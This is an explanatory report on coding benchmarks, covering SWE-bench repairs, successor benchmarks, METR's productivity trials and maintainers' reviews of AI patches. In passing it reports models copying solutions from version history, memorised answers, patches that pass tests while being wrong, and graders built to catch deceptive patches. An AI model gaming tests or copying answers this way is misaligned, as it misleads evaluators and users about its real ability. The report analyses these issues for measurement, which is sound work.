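Dan and colleagues also had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. If an engineer corrected a description, a colleague who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

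| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment doesn't work properly | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The largest group is unrelated to the quality of the task descriptions. For example, the software for the Go projects ran every test in the project and sometimes ran out of memory.

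On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. None of the systems had internet access. Most failures of strong models on the old version therefore seem to have come from the benchmark rather than the models. In one task, agents must list the applications on a Mac. The old description led them to report `Sample.app` where the test expected `Sample`, and none of the agents that Dan and colleagues ran on the old version solved it. After the description was changed to specify removing the `.app` ending, five systems that they compared all solved it.

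This doesn't mean that Opus 5 can solve 99.4% of real issues, because a repaired description often states the exact text or value that a test checks for, which people who report bugs seldom know. Some tasks with lenient tests may also remain, since Dan and colleagues discarded only the ones they found. They acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't prevent a model from reproducing solutions memorized in training.

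### How far to trust OpenAI's verdict

OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because they rank its models against its competitors'. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents after some models copied solutions from the version history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After the change, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro in July 2026.

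Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can check them. He also points out that OpenAI now reports scores on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, without describing its contents. By contrast, outsiders can inspect the tasks in Pro.

But evidence from outside OpenAI also supports the main finding. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks as too strict. Scale AI, which had reason to defend its own benchmark, repaired or removed 66% of the tasks. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, reports that Pro's tests accept 8% of wrong patches and reject 25% of correct ones. At those rates, a model that always wrote correct patches would score 75%, close to the limit implied by OpenAI's figures.

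A score may be too high or too low, depending on how the company obtained it. An agent that ran on the original Pro tasks and could not look up solutions was probably more capable than its score indicated, because so many of the tests were unfair or faulty. If the agent had access to the fixes, its score could be too high by 15 points or more. On Verified, memorisation also raises scores by an uncertain amount. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for other kinds of programming work, reports that Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious tasks out of its main figures.

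For the same reasons, a difference of a few points between two leading models on either benchmark is weak evidence about which one understands code better. But neither lenient tests nor memorized solutions plausibly explain most of the rise in scores since 2023, when Claude 2 solved under 2% of the original tasks.

### What came after

No single benchmark has replaced Verified and Pro. OpenAI called for new tasks written by experienced developers but did not recommend a successor. Several newer benchmarks use such tasks. Artificial Analysis switched from Pro to Datacurve's DeepSWE. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Datacurve, the company commissioned 113 new tasks for DeepSWE, so no public pull request contains the answers. The average reference solution has 668 lines.

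*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The median request has 148 words and the median solution changes 471 lines. Each task has its own grading program, which gives partial credit. Pigott checked that the reference solution gets full marks and an unchanged project gets none. For nearly half the tasks, the grading program also had to classify other patches correctly, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a significant difference. These scores are low partly because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult. They are still better evidence of ability than a higher score on Verified, since the solutions had never been public. Pigott has released only 24 of the tasks, to keep the solutions from becoming public.

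Some newer benchmarks are meant to be more like ordinary work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives the agent a short message of the kind a colleague might send, without Pro's long list of requirements. Another AI agent then follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submission, to avoid rejecting unexpected solutions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. The best system, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of its tasks. There are only ten tasks, so a different selection could have changed that figure a good deal.

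Other benchmarks test whether agents can write a whole program rather than change an existing one. The SWE-bench team released one, ProgramBench, in May 2026. *E2E-SWE* (2026) also has agents build complete projects from a specification, but it bases them on public projects, so agents may again be reproducing code from memory. To check for this, *E2E-SWE* splits each agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 words or symbols and counts how many also occur in the original project. More than half of the runs matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks for three Claude models, and on none of the tasks for eight other models.

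Newer benchmarks can have faulty tests too. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out tasks on a command line. The auditors damaged correct outputs and submitted them to the official tests. In 6 of the 66 tasks, the tests accepted an output that reviewers had confirmed was defective.

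## METR's trials and the gap between scores and working programmers' results

None of these benchmarks measures how much a coding assistant helps a programmer at work. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied this directly. It ran its best-known trial in early 2025, when the best models could solve between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In that trial, experienced developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI than when they couldn't.

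### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed bugs and new features they wanted to work on anyway, each meant to take no more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

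On tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens. Fixing the tasks in advance was important because AI could otherwise seem to raise productivity just by leading people to write longer code or split one job into several.

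The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and experts in machine learning 38%.

A model that solves many tasks can still slow people down. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Prompting the model and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and repairing a usable answer takes another 25. If the answer is unusable, the developer then spends the full hour doing the task by hand. If 40% of the answers are usable, the average time is 15 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes, slightly longer than working without AI. If 80% are usable, it falls to 47 minutes. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions,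 and most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

The trial was small, and its estimate depends partly on a statistical correction. The raw average times differed by 34%, but random assignment gave the AI group slightly harder tasks, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the developers' forecasts. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others.

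A more important limitation is that the developers knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had done before. One developer who was new to Git hooks thought AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server that had to pass visible tests. That task is much more like a benchmark problem than the work in METR's trial.

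### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish a speed-up.

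The estimates are probably too low, because developers withheld many of the tasks on which AI would help most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 30 hours to 12, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no saving.

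Other developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some participants didn't finish the tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. People who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

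Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but call their data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter rather than giving a best guess.

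Asking developers how much time they save would avoid the problem of refusals, but the first trial showed that their answers can be very wrong. METR (2026) still surveyed AI users that spring about speed and the value of their work, and describes surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence.

### Newer evidence of gains

The 2025 slowdown no longer describes current tools. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show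 how much time either saves over working without AI. It also uses a single task with an easily measured goal, and a faster script isn't necessarily one that other people can maintain.

METR has also examined whether AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate is based on benchmark results, so it can't independently confirm that benchmark scores reflect useful work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

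OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's own researchers give them, with figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, and between August and mid-October they were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

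OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone. Based on the success rates for the two types of work, a team that gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks would see 52% of them succeed. If it switched to four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model.

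The figures also include only work that agents finish alone, though a partly finished task can still save time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports on an earlier OpenAI study in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about the agents' weak research judgement and "AI slop". Some of the time agents save may therefore go into checking and cleaning up their work.

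The largest field study is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which analysed 300 million records of work, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at those that had just adopted it with how it changed at those that hadn't yet. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose less. With agents, the delay came from code review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes had to be revised. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and early adopters may differ from other companies, but it covers far more ordinary programming than METR's trials do.

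### What reviewers refuse

A change succeeds on SWE-bench if it passes the tests, but in a real project it also needs approval from a maintainer, one of the developers who decide what goes into the project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, or accepted, years before. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the models hadn't been told to write proper ones.

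Depending on the model, the maintainers would have merged between about a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They would have merged only 68% of the human changes, although all of these had already been merged into the projects. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes merged scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI changes. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with automated tests.

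The size of this gap is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The comparison is also unequal because human developers had usually revised their changes after reviewers commented, while the agents had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

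METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when a maintainer had to approve the change. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length, but the gap is still large enough to change what a score seems to mean in practice.

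The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes that had passed. Some didn't resolve the issue properly, some resolved it but broke something else in the project, and the rest worked but were badly written, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. GPT-5's changes had more problems of this last kind than the Anthropic models' changes.

METR had found a wider range of problems in a smaller review, its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first developer trial and passed the human developers' tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as they were.

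Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other weaknesses such as brittle or unreadable code. One had passed even though its main functionality was wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time such tasks had taken the maintainers. So the agent had done a useful part of the work, though none of its changes were ready to merge. The review had no human-written changes for comparison, and METR's staff, who did not maintain the projects, may have been stricter or more lenient than the real reviewers.

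### Three explanations of the gap

A model can pass the tests and still disappoint programmers because it misunderstands the code, because it lacks knowledge that the project's developers never wrote down, or because the benchmark didn't require maintainable code. Only the first reason is direct evidence that the model lacks semantic understanding.

The clearest evidence of misunderstanding is the changes that passed the tests but that maintainers refused because they didn't work or broke something else. In METR's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed despite faults in their main function. The wrong patches that Yu and colleagues caught with stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified are similar evidence. But a model that understood the code may still write a wrong change because it misread a vague issue or overlooked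 a case that a careful programmer could also miss.

The first developer trial has the best evidence on unwritten knowledge. One participant said that AI behaved like a new contributor and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to give to the model. A model could understand all the code it was shown and still delete that line. Missing knowledge could also explain why AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks, but it could equally be that experts already do such tasks so quickly that there is little time to save.

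Benchmarks built from old issues have the same problem. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues to discuss them with colleagues, often at length, so the description alone may leave out what the developers agreed. A model taking the benchmark usually can't ask for clarification, as a person could.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain the results of the smaller review, though. METR read all 18 issues and concluded that none required private information. The projects discuss their work publicly and document their rules well. The agent still left out tests and documentation that any regular contributor would know to include.

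Those omissions fit the third explanation. To fix the Django bug that let usernames end in a line break, the developers changed one symbol in a pattern. A model could instead add a separate check for line breaks elsewhere. Usernames would then work correctly and the tests would pass, but anyone changing the rules later would have to find and edit two places. A maintainer could reasonably refuse this change even if the model had understood exactly what the program did.

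In the smaller review, faults in tests, documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed the developers' tests as in changes that failed them. One group had only four changes and the other 11, so this is weak evidence that test scores are a poor measure of these qualities. Training may make the problem worse, since METR suspects that models trained with automatic tests as the reward improve faster at what tests can check than at what they can't.

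If agents fall short mainly because nobody asked them to meet a project's standards, clearer instructions should help. METR thinks better prompts could remove many of the complaints about quality and conventions, but it didn't test this in either review. One could test it by giving an agent the project's written rules, letting it respond to a reviewer's comments, and seeing which changes the maintainers still reject. If they rejected most of those changes because the code behaved incorrectly, misunderstanding would be the more likely cause. Rejections over undocumented conventions would suggest that the agent lacked knowledge of the project.

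Benchmark designers can also measure code quality directly. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents change the same code repeatedly and tracks how verbose and badly structured it becomes, as well as whether it passes tests. Quality problems accumulated with successive changes, which a benchmark with a single change per task can't reveal.

How much each explanation contributes today is unknown, because the newest model in METR's larger review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Maintainers would have to review work by current agents to find out. The explanations' relative contributions were already changing among the models reviewed. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers still refused many of the additional passing changes for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.
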